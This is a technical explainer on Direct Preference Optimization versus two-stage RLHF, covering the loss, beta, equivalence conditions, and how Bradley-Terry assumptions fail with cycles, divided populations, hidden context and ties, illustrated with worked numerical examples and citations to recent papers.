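$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

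The first is the loss that Stiennon and colleagues used, and the second changes only the formula for the reward. The networks are nearly the same too. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers often start the reward model and the policy from the same checkpoint. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the same textbook, Lambert warns that people often misread DPO as only training a policy, when at its core it is learning a reward model.

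To see how a training program computes the loss for a pair, suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −42 under the policy and −43 under the reference policy, and the rejected response has −38 and −37.5 respectively. The policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 1 and lowered that of the rejected response by 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 and the loss is 0.621. Before training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every implicit reward is 0 and every pair has a loss of 0.693. Training has slightly reduced the loss on this pair, although the policy still gives the rejected response about 55 times the probability of the chosen one.

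The same substitution works for rankings of more than two responses. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, picks the first-placed response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then the second from those that remain, and so on. At each step, every term contains the same factor of $Z(x)$, which cancels. According to Lambert, this version is used far less than the pairwise one.

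### Solving the example with each method

Suppose people compare A, B and C an unlimited number of times, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Two-stage RLHF fits the rewards, up to an added constant, and then finds the policy that maximises the penalised objective. This is the policy in the table above.

DPO reaches the same policy without computing the reward of 2 or the partition function of 4.710. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) treat minimizing the population loss as predicting a binary label, for which the best prediction is the true log-odds of each preference. These log-odds are 1 for A against B and 1 for B against C. To match log-odds of 1, the ratio of the two responses' probabilities must be $e$ times their ratio under the reference policy. A must therefore be 0.5/0.3 ×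 2.718 = 4.53 times as probable as B, and B must be 0.3/0.2 × 2.718 = 4.08 times as probable as C. Since the three probabilities must add up to 1, they are 0.784 for A, 0.173 for B and 0.042 for C.

### What beta does

Halving $\beta$ to 0.5 makes it cheaper to leave the reference policy, and the optimal policy moves further.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
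| Optimal policy, $\beta = 1$ | 0.784 | 0.173 | 0.042 |
| Implicit reward, $\beta = 1$ | 0.450 | −0.550 | −1.550 |
| Optimal policy, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.919 | 0.075 | 0.007 |
| Implicit reward, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.304 | −0.696 | −1.696 |

The implicit rewards still differ by exactly 1 and 2, because the preferences have not changed, but β changes how far the probabilities must move for a one-point difference. The odds of A against B grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$.

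Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summaries. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 between two responses makes the ratio of their probabilities about 22,000 times what it is under the reference model. Small changes per token can produce this factor, because the probability of a response is a product over its tokens. For two 40-token responses, it is enough to raise each token's probability by 13% in one and lower it by 12% in the other.

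Two-stage RLHF uses $\beta$ only in the second stage, so developers can try several values with one reward model. In DPO, $\beta$ is part of the loss, so each new value needs a new training run. But Lambert argues that $\beta$ is easier to tune in DPO than in reinforcement learning because it sets the KL distance from the reference policy explicitly. However, $\beta$ determines that distance only for a given set of rewards and at the exact optimum. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.19 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.43 at $\beta = 0.5$. It would also be 0.43 at $\beta = 1$ if people's preferences were twice as strong, with rewards of 4, 2 and 0, because only the ratio $r/\beta$ enters the formula for the optimal policy.

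### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss on one pair is $-\sigma(-m)$ times the difference between the gradients of the two rewards. For the implicit reward, the gradient is $\beta\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, because the reference policy is frozen. Substituting this gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\hat m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

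where $\hat m$ is the margin in implicit rewards. (The appendix to the DPO paper has the chosen and rejected responses swapped inside the logistic function, which would give the most weight to the pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The main text has them the right way round.)

The bracketed term is the direction that raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-\hat m)$ is the same per-example weight as in reward modelling, but computed from implicit rewards.

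The DPO loss has no KL term, so $\beta$ acts through this weight. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of a chosen response by 10 relative to the rejected one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 1 and the weight is 0.27, so the pair still has considerable influence. At $\beta = 0.5$, the margin is 5 and the weight is 0.007, so the pair barely moves the policy further from the reference.

Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without the weight can make the language model degenerate. Their evidence comes from a baseline called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with an adjustable coefficient on the second part. When this coefficient is 1, the gradient is the bracket above with no weight in front. Asked to summarise a post about a woman who had not answered her texts, the resulting model wrote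 "girl" and then "when" over and over. The researchers think this happens because nothing limits how far training can lower the rejected response's probability. They left the baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments because its output was mostly meaningless. They print two such samples and no scores, which gives little indication of how much the weight matters.

The mathematics supports their explanation, though. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) write the gradients of both losses over unlimited data, and in each case the weight on a pair becomes the true preference probability minus the predicted one. If 73.1% of people prefer A to B, the average push towards A is $0.731 - \sigma(\hat m)$, which starts at 0.231 and falls to zero when the margin reaches 1. Without the weight, every preference would push equally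 hard, so the average push towards A would stay at $0.731 - 0.269 = 0.462$ however far apart the probabilities already were. Training would keep driving B's probability down relative to A's, even though more than a quarter of people preferred B. The weight therefore both emphasises the pairs that the policy gets wrong and lets the loss respond to how strong a preference is.

### Every reward has a policy to match

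The implicit reward is computed from a set of probabilities that must add up to 1, which seems to limit the rewards it can represent. If it did, DPO might be unable to learn some preferences that a separate reward model could.

Strictly, most rewards are not the implicit rewards of any policy. In the example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would require probabilities of 3.695, 0.815 and 0.2 at $\beta = 1$. But adding the same constant to all of a prompt's rewards changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues therefore call two rewards *equivalent* if their difference depends only on the prompt, and group equivalent rewards into classes. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 are in the same class as 2, 1 and 0, whereas 4, 2 and 0 are in another.

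Their Theorem 1 states that if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability and $\beta$ is positive, every class contains a reward of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. To prove this, let $r$ be any reward in the class and $\pi^*$ its optimal policy. By the inverted formula, subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from $r$ gives $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is in the same class because the subtracted term depends only on the prompt. In the example, subtracting 1.550 turns rewards of 2, 1 and 0 into 0.450, −0.550 and −1.550. For rewards of 102, 101 and 100, subtracting 101.550 gives the same result.

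The DPO paper also shows that each class has only one implicit reward. If adding $f(x)$ to one implicit reward produced another, the second policy would be the first multiplied by $e^{f(x)/\beta}$. Each policy's probabilities add up to 1, so the multiplier must be 1 and $f(x)$ must be 0. DPO thus fixes the constant that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free for every prompt, much as statisticians do by making the scores sum to zero.

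The constant $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the net value of the optimal policy on prompt $x$, so at the optimum the implicit reward of a response is its reward minus the best achievable net value. PPO's value function supplies a similar baseline, without which the gradient estimates can be very noisy. Rafailov and colleagues consider it an advantage of DPO that its reward needs no baseline. Even with the constant fixed, implicit rewards are not comparable between prompts. For example, three excellent responses to another prompt, with rewards of 12, 11 and 10, would have the same implicit rewards as A, B and C if the reference probabilities were the same.

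Theorem 1 guarantees that each class of rewards has a matching policy, or distribution over responses, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular neural network can produce that distribution.

### What the equivalence needs

Calling DPO and two-stage RLHF equivalent can mean that they return the same policy, or that they both return the best policy for the reward behind people's choices. The first claim requires fewer assumptions.

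Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and Bradley-Terry reward modelling lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, the policy class contains the solution, and both methods optimise exactly. The proof does not require the Bradley-Terry model to be true. If people's choices violate it, both methods still fit the same wrong model to the same data, so they reach the same result.

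For the shared policy to be the best one, the preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model. Wills and colleagues give an exact test: the log-odds must add up to zero around every triangle of responses. Here, the log-odds from A to B, B to C and back to A add up to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If people preferred A to C only 73.1% of the time, the sum would be 1 and no set of scores would fit, even though everyone could still agree on the order.

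The reference policy must give every response some probability. If it gave a response zero probability, the KL penalty for producing that response would be infinite, so no reward could bring it into the optimal policy, and its implicit reward would be undefined. Language models meet this condition in principle, because their output layer gives every token a positive, though possibly tiny, probability.

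The derivation also assumes the policy can be any distribution. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call this the tabular assumption, because it amounts to a table with a separate adjustable entry for every prompt and response. No real language model has such a table, and when the policy cannot represent the optimum, the two methods can disagree even with unlimited data. Shi and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, both methods reach the optimum as long as the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent the one optimal policy.

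The comparisons must also determine the differences between rewards. In the example, comparing A with B and B with C is enough, because the model then determines the difference between A and C. If nobody had compared C with anything, the DPO loss would be the same for any probability of C, provided that A stayed 4.53 times as probable as B. Probabilities of 0.082, 0.018 and 0.900 for A, B and C would fit as well as 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. There must also be enough votes for their frequencies to approach the true ones. With $10^{188}$ possible responses, no dataset satisfies this condition literally, so both methods rely on the network to generalise from the pairs in its training data.

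Finally, the optimisation must be exact. DPO has to minimise one loss, while two-stage RLHF has to fit the reward model and then solve the reinforcement learning problem, which PPO does only approximately.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for one more condition, that the RLHF-optimal policy must give the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. They are right that this condition can fail. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy gives them 0.129, 0.854 and 0.017, so it produces B far more often than A even though people prefer A. But the derivation of DPO does not use this condition. The implicit rewards of A and B are 0.947 and −0.053, which differ by exactly 1, the correct difference. Two-stage RLHF has the same optimum, as Yang and colleagues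 acknowledge, so the example is not evidence that the methods differ.

It is better read as a warning about the objective that both methods share. Neither method guarantees that the policy will favour the preferred response outright. Wills and colleagues point out that a positive margin means only that the policy gives the preferred response better odds against the other one than the reference policy does. A developer who wants A to be more probable than B here can choose a $\beta$ below about 0.35, or start from a better reference policy.

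None of these conditions restricts who or what wrote the compared responses. At the exact optimum, each margin equals the log-odds of the preference, however often the pair occurs in the data. The standard DPO recipe draws both responses from the reference policy, but practice has moved away from this. Lambert describes datasets in which a strong model judges responses from several other models. For SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, two open models released in 2025, the developers took the chosen responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The source of the responses matters when the data are limited or the policy cannot fit every pair.

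| Assumption | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Log-odds equal differences in the explicit reward | Log-odds equal differences in the implicit reward |
| Reward | The reward model can represent the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt | No separate model; the policy must express the reward through its probabilities |
| Policy | Can represent the optimal policy for the learned reward | Can represent the optimal policy for the true reward |
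| Reference policy | Gives every response some probability | Gives every response some probability |
| Optimisation | Exact in both stages | Exact in its single stage |
| Source of compared responses, in theory | Any, if the comparisons determine all reward differences | Any, if the comparisons determine all reward differences |
| Source of compared responses, in practice | For the OpenAI summaries, a mix of people, supervised models and earlier PPO policies | In the standard recipe, the reference policy; often other models |

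## What both losses assume about human judgements

Even when people's choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, two-stage RLHF and DPO reach the same policy under the conditions that Swamy and colleagues set out. A false assumption about human judgement therefore usually harms both methods in the same way, and switching methods does not fix the problem.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) derive the formula in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* from several assumptions about labelling. Every response has one true score. Each labeller perceives that score plus a personal bias, and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between a labeller's two biases is random and follows the same logistic distribution for every pair of responses. Under these assumptions, labellers disagree only because their biases vary at random, and no group consistently wants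 something different.

### What the loss recovers when the model is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming that scores exist. For each pair of responses, what the data contain is a preference probability $p$, the share of comparisons that the first response wins. They prove that the population loss equals

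$$\mathcal{L} = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_{x,\{y,y'\}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

where the average runs over pairs in proportion to how often labelers compare them. If some set of scores reproduces every preference probability, minimising the loss recovers those probabilities. If none does, the result is the closest Bradley-Terry model, and "closest" depends on which pairs the dataset happens to contain. DPO ends at the same compromise if its policy can represent any distribution.

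To check this, Pukdee and colleagues trained small networks on two synthetic datasets of comparisons among 16 items. One dataset followed the Bradley-Terry model. The other was altered to violate the model while keeping the same best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the networks learned scores near the same target on both datasets, but their predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the first and 6.6 on the second. More data can't remove the part of the error that comes from the Bradley-Terry model.

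They also prove that the Bradley-Terry model holds whenever the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. The score is then $\log(p_+/p_-)$. In the recipe where a 32-billion-parameter model generates every chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model generates every rejected one, the data fit Bradley-Terry perfectly if the two models generate their responses independently. No person has judged anything, so a good fit is not evidence that the scores measure what people want. With $\beta = 1$ and the small model as the reference policy, the ideal DPO policy is the large model.

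When someone writes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two responses clearly depend on each other. Pukdee and colleagues treat this dependence as a warning that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit. It doesn't prove a misfit, because the preference probabilities can still follow the model.

### Choice probabilities that depend only on score differences

Edited pairs also show a problem with assuming that choices depend only on score differences. Suppose that A and B are good summaries in different styles, and A′ is A with a spelling mistake. People split evenly between A and B. They nearly always choose A over A′, because the mistake is the only difference. But they choose B over A′ only slightly more than half the time, because style matters more to them than spelling. No scores can reproduce this pattern, because the even split requires A and B to have equal scores, and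 then both would beat A′ equally often.

| Pair | People's choices | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 67% |
| A over A′ | 98% | 81% |
| B over A′ | 52% | 69% |

If the three pairs are compared equally often, the fit puts A about 0.69 points above B. With $\beta = 0.5$, either method would then quadruple the odds of A against B, although people like them equally.

The numbers are invented, but labelers do sometimes strongly prefer one of two nearly identical texts. They preferred OpenAI's minimally edited summaries to the originals 84% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.7 points. Measuring how badly the formula fits would also require comparing both versions with unrelated summaries.

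### Transitivity and cycles

A preference is transitive if people who favour A over B and B over C also favour A over C. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) sets out several grades of transitivity for probabilities. Suppose that A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time, the moderate version at least 60% and the strong version at least 70%. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter than all three and requires 78%.

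Preferences that form a cycle cannot be ranked. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, with equal numbers of comparisons. The best fit gives all three equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair, because raising A's score would improve the prediction for A against B but worsen the one for C against A by just as much. This fit's average loss is 0.693, against 0.637 for the true probabilities.

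When the rewards are equal, reinforcement learning cannot improve on the reference policy. DPO also learns equal implicit rewards for the three responses, so if these are the only possible responses, it returns the reference policy too. Both methods therefore give the same result as if people had no preferences.

If people's preferences stay the same but labelers compare A with B, and B with C, twice as often as they compare C with A, the tie disappears. The best fit places A 0.17 points above B and B 0.17 above C. It predicts that A beats C 58% of the time, whereas people choose C over A 67% of the time.

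A cycle can arise even when every individual is consistent. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, each pair splits two to one, as in the example. Okahara and colleagues describe such mixtures as a common explanation for cycles, and also cite experiments on inconsistent human judgement going back to 1969.

Most pairs in language-model data get only one label, so it is hard to tell how often real cycles occur. If three responses are equally good and each pair gets one random vote, the votes form a cycle a quarter of the time, so a count of cycles in a dataset with one label per pair would mostly measure noise.

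### Independent labels

The likelihood behind both losses treats labels as independent, but one labeler usually contributes many labels, all shaped by the same tastes and habits. Suppose 60% of people choose A over B about 95% of the time, and the other 40% almost never do. One vote from each of 100 people estimates A's share with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Ten votes from each of ten people also give 100 labels, but the standard error is about 15 points. The same problem arises when ten people each label ten similar pairs.

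With a limited number of labelers, this dependence makes the data look more informative than they are, and both methods can fit the tastes of a few people. It would not change what either method learned from unlimited labels by a representative population.

Fang and colleagues point out that the usual statistical theory also assumes that pairs are chosen independently of the items' quality. The OpenAI data violate this assumption because later batches included summaries from policies trained on earlier labels. Such selection affects only how precisely the data determine the scores if the Bradley-Terry model holds, but otherwise it also changes which imperfect fit minimises the loss.

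### A divided population

Suppose that 60% of people favour A by 3 units and 40% favour B by 10, and that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with their own scores. The overall probability of choosing A is

$$0.6\,\sigma(3) + 0.4\,\sigma(-10) = 0.572$$

The log-odds that A is preferred are 0.29, so a reward model scores A 0.29 points above B, and the DPO margin at the optimum is the same. But B's average utility is 2.2 higher than A's, since $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 10 = -2.2$. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probabilities and $\beta = 0.1$, both methods produce A 95% of the time. A policy that maximised average utility with the same KL penalty would almost always produce B.

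The minority's strong preference gets lost because nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time. People who favour B by 10 units already choose it more than 99.99% of the time, so raising their preference to 100 units would barely change the data. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that the standard approach gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that average utility is the natural target. They show that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of people's rewards ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards consistent with their preferences, and unequal weights would need a special justification. But the average treats one person's unit of reward as equal to another's. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 10 means that someone chooses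 very consistently, but not necessarily that they care very much. A rule that favours the strongest preferences also has risks, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) acknowledge in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The example shows that both methods can depart from average utility, but the choice of target is still a question of values.

### The Borda count and hidden context

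Siththaranjan and colleagues treat a divided population as one case of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a labeler's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the labeler's income, instructions or passing mood. They prove that when people compare uniformly random pairs, the fitted scores rank responses by *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule in which a candidate earns a point for each rival that a voter ranks below them.

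The proof is short if each response has its own adjustable score. At the best fit, raising or lowering one score slightly makes no difference to the loss, which requires that

$$\sum_j p_{ij} = \sum_j \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

for every response $i$. The left side is the response's actual total of win probabilities and the right side is the predicted total. A higher score means a higher predicted total against the same field, so the scores must have the same order as the actual win rates.

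Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admission. Most users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. The information costs them a moment's irritation, while a poorer student might need it to afford college. Comparisons record only that most users prefer the answer without it. (The theorem's users choose without random error. Under that assumption, A would win exactly 60% of the time in the example above, for a gap of 0.41.)

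The Borda order matches the order of average utility if the variation due to hidden context has the same distribution for every response and is independent between responses, apart from some unusual distributions. Ordinary noise can meet this condition, but Pell Grant information doesn't, because its value varies far more between users than the value of most other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned scores can rank responses differently from average utility even if a majority prefers the response with higher average utility in every pair. A labeler who wants response A to win can also exploit the Borda rule by choosing other responses over A's main rival, even when the rival is better.

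Shirali and colleagues extend the Borda result to DPO's implicit reward and show that this reward can depend strongly on how alternatives are sampled. In one example, one group gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and an equally large group gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two share the rest equally, DPO's implicit reward is highest for the second response, but at 4% it is highest for the first. Unlimited data would not remove this dependence, because the loss weights comparisons by how often they are sampled.

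In another of their examples, one group strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest implicit reward, although their average utility is the lowest. The effect is small here. Medium summaries win only 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so at $\beta = 0.5$ their odds would rise by less than 3%.

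The best evidence from language-model data comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which Anthropic's labelers judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A model trained on the combined data isn't given the instruction behind each judgement, so its single score has to reflect both criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part separately and on the two combined, then tested them with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to obtain harmful answers. For each prompt, they checked whether the model scored a harmful response above a safe one.

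| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution of scores, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution of scores, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use their remedy, which learns a probability distribution over scores for each response. A wide distribution signals that the labels conflict, and ranking responses by a low percentile of their distributions penalises the wide ones. This nearly halved the rate for the ordinary combined model but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. The experiment tested scorers and did not train a chatbot against them. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026)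 also replaces the single score with a distribution, but over a fixed set of ratings. This distribution can have two peaks where labelers disagree. DPO has no direct equivalent, because a response's probability under the policy yields only one implicit reward.

### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

A better algorithm could not detect the divided population from these data and correct for it, because a population that all shared a mild preference for A of 0.29 points would produce the same 57.2% vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover even the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many there are.

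Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate three explanations for a split vote. In the earlier example, 22 votes divided evenly between two summaries of a post about a road trip. Each voter might have chosen at random, half might have firmly preferred one summary and half the other, or all might have considered the summaries equal and picked one only because the form required it. Anonymous votes look the same in all three cases.

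Asking the same person twice helps distinguish lasting disagreement between people from a mild preference they all share. In the 60/40 example, two different people disagree about A and B 49% of the time, but one person asked twice changes their answer only about 5% of the time. If everyone shared the same mild preference, both figures would be 49%. Letting people abstain also reveals hidden ties. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated questions and an abstain option together identify all three quantities in their model: the overall preference, the lasting disagreement and the share of non-choices.

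This approach requires a lot of data. The simulations used 512 anonymous votes on each question, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 votes with an abstain option, whereas preference datasets often have one vote per pair. When people answer the same question twice, the second answer also has to be a fresh judgement, but they may remember their first.

Even when we know that groups exist, pairwise comparisons may not be enough to identify what each one wants. If half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if the halves rank them B, A, C and C, A, B. Rankings of all three would distinguish the two populations, because the middle response is always B in the first and A in the second. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*,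 prove more generally that binary comparisons cannot identify hidden types of annotator, while comparisons among three responses can.

### Learning from annotator groups

With richer data, developers can fit a mixture, in which each type of annotator has its own scores or its own policy. One version adapts DPO through expectation-maximisation. It starts by guessing each type's policy, estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, retrains each policy on the labels weighted by those probabilities, and repeats the last two steps. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to moving from an election with one winner to one with several. A mixture suits a product that can give different users different answers, but the developers have to train and store several policies and work out which one a new user should get.

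The two methods differ when everyone must share one policy. Shirali and colleagues show that a little information about annotators can improve DPO. If each comparison comes with another by the same person, an approximate correction moves the result towards average utility. If all types of annotator label every pair, they can construct a DPO-style loss that converges to the right policy, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They prove that no such direct loss can use the remaining pairs and still converge to the right policy.

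Explicit reward models avoid this restriction. A developer can fit one for each type, average their scores and optimise a single policy against the average, though this requires training and storing more models. Very strong preferences would still be difficult to estimate. Someone who favours B by 10 units chooses A about once in 22,000 comparisons, so it is hard to distinguish a preference of 10 from one of 7 using a dataset of ordinary size.

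### Ties

The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for "these are equally good". Developers often discard such pairs. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote the developers of Meta's Llama 3 models, who dropped pairs of similar responses before DPO training. Whether this distorts the rewards depends on how ties arise. In a model that Roger Davidson published in 1970, the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$ is

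$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j} + 2\nu\, e^{(r_i + r_j)/2}}$$

and the last term in the denominator, divided by the whole denominator, is the probability of a tie. With $\nu = 1$, equally good responses tie half the time.

If A leads B by one point, A wins 39% of comparisons, B wins 14% and 47% are ties. Among the decided comparisons, A wins 73.1%, so dropping the ties recovers the correct gap of 1. If people must choose and settle ties by chance, A wins 62.2% and the fitted gap falls to 0.5. Halving every gap has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling $\beta$.

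An older model, by Rao and Kupper, assumes that people declare a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. If the threshold is set so that equal responses again tie half the time, dropping the ties inflates the one-point gap to 1.47. The usual practice of dropping ties is therefore harmless under Davidson's model but exaggerates preferences under Rao and Kupper's.

Chen and colleagues built both models into the DPO loss, so that a tied pair pulls the margin towards zero. They tested this on two translation tasks and on summaries of Reddit posts. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO worsened results at nearly every distance from the reference policy. Policies trained on ties with the new losses performed about as well as those trained with ordinary DPO without ties, and stayed closer to the reference.

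In one translation task with $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary DPO trained only on clear preferences gave new tied pairs margins with a standard deviation of 13, which means near-certainty about one response or the other. With the Rao-Kupper loss, the standard deviation was 1.3. The "ties" came from automatic quality scores or a DPO model's small margins, not from people who said they could not choose, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about human indecision. Using the method with people requires a tie option on the form and a value for the tie parameter, which the team fixed by assumption.

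### Preference models and Nash learning

Tie models still give each response one score, so they can't represent a cycle. A general preference model can, because it takes the prompt and both responses as input and outputs the probability that people prefer the first, without restricting that probability to a function of score differences. This leaves more to estimate from the data. Fang and colleagues count $n(n-1)/2$ free probabilities for $n$ items, while the Bradley-Terry model has $n-1$ free parameters. For ten responses, that is 45 instead of 9. Ranking is also slower, since comparing 16 responses with one another takes 120 evaluations, whereas a reward model needs 16.

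Without scores there is no reward to maximise, so training needs another goal. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each submit a response and the preference model picks the winner. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. In the A-B-C cycle, it produces each response a third of the time. By contrast, the Bradley-Terry fit leaves a reference policy of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 where it was, and an opponent that always answers C would beat that policy 53% of the time. (A KL penalty would place the Nash solution somewhere between the two.)

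Nash learning can also be less sensitive to sampling. In the three-response example from Shirali and colleagues, the second response narrowly beats each of the others in direct votes. If the preference model has learned each probability accurately, the second response is therefore the equilibrium whether the third makes up 2% or 4% of the alternatives.

It does not help the minority in the 60/40 example. A wins 57.2% of votes, so without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy always produces A. A preference model represents which response wins each comparison but has no information about how strongly the minority objects.

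The method loses much of DPO's simplicity because it trains a separate preference model and then approximates the equilibrium with deep reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also describes versions that learn from a fixed dataset, but these still make optimisation harder in order to model preferences more flexibly.

### Whether the right order is enough

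Sun and colleagues reply to some of these worries by arguing that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to find the best one. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward does this, even if it predicts the wrong preference probabilities. They call this property *order consistency* and show that training an ordinary classifier is another way to pursue it. The classifier learns to label each response separately as a winner or a loser, and its log-odds serve as the reward.

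This is a good answer to the objection that people's errors may not follow a logistic curve. If they follow a normal curve instead, the fitted gaps will be somewhat wrong but the order can survive. More generally, under strong stochastic transitivity, a response that wins a direct comparison does at least as well against every other opponent, so ranking by Borda count cannot reverse the two. The argument does not apply to cycles, which have no order to recover, or to the 60/40 population, where the fitted order is the reverse of the order by average utility. It assumes that each response has one true score and that labelers are right more often when the gap between scores is larger.

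How useful a correct ranking is also depends on the optimiser. Best-of-N sampling needs only the order of the rewards, because it picks the same response under any increasing transformation of them. With a KL penalty, the sizes of the gaps also matter. For the earlier reference policy of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with $\beta = 1$, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give an optimal policy that produces B 17% of the time. Rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0 have the same order, but the optimal policy for them produces B 34% of the time. In two-stage RLHF, a developer can at least inspect the rewards and rescale them before training the policy.

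DPO has no such intermediate step. Its loss turns fitted gaps directly into probability ratios, so an error in a gap is an error in the policy even if the order is right. Order consistency guarantees that DPO raises the probability of better responses by a larger factor relative to the reference policy, but the size of that factor may still be wrong. Order consistency would be enough if $\beta$ were close to zero, where the ideal policy puts nearly all its probability on the top response, or if someone used the trained policy only to rank responses by implicit reward.

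Sun and colleagues also see no theoretical need to compare only answers to the same prompt when training an explicit reward model, since the same network computes every score. This conclusion does not apply to standard DPO. Differences in quality tend to be larger across prompts, which should make cross-prompt labels more reliable. Under their assumptions of normally distributed rewards and moderately skilled labelers, about 67.5% of same-prompt labels are correct. If average quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies between answers to one prompt, about 72.5% of cross-prompt labels would be correct.

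This assumes that people can judge answers to different questions on a common scale, which is hard. Even if they can, the DPO derivation does not apply, because the two answers would have different partition functions and $\beta\log Z(x_1) - \beta\log Z(x_2)$ would remain in the margin instead of cancelling.

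## What DPO training does to response probabilities

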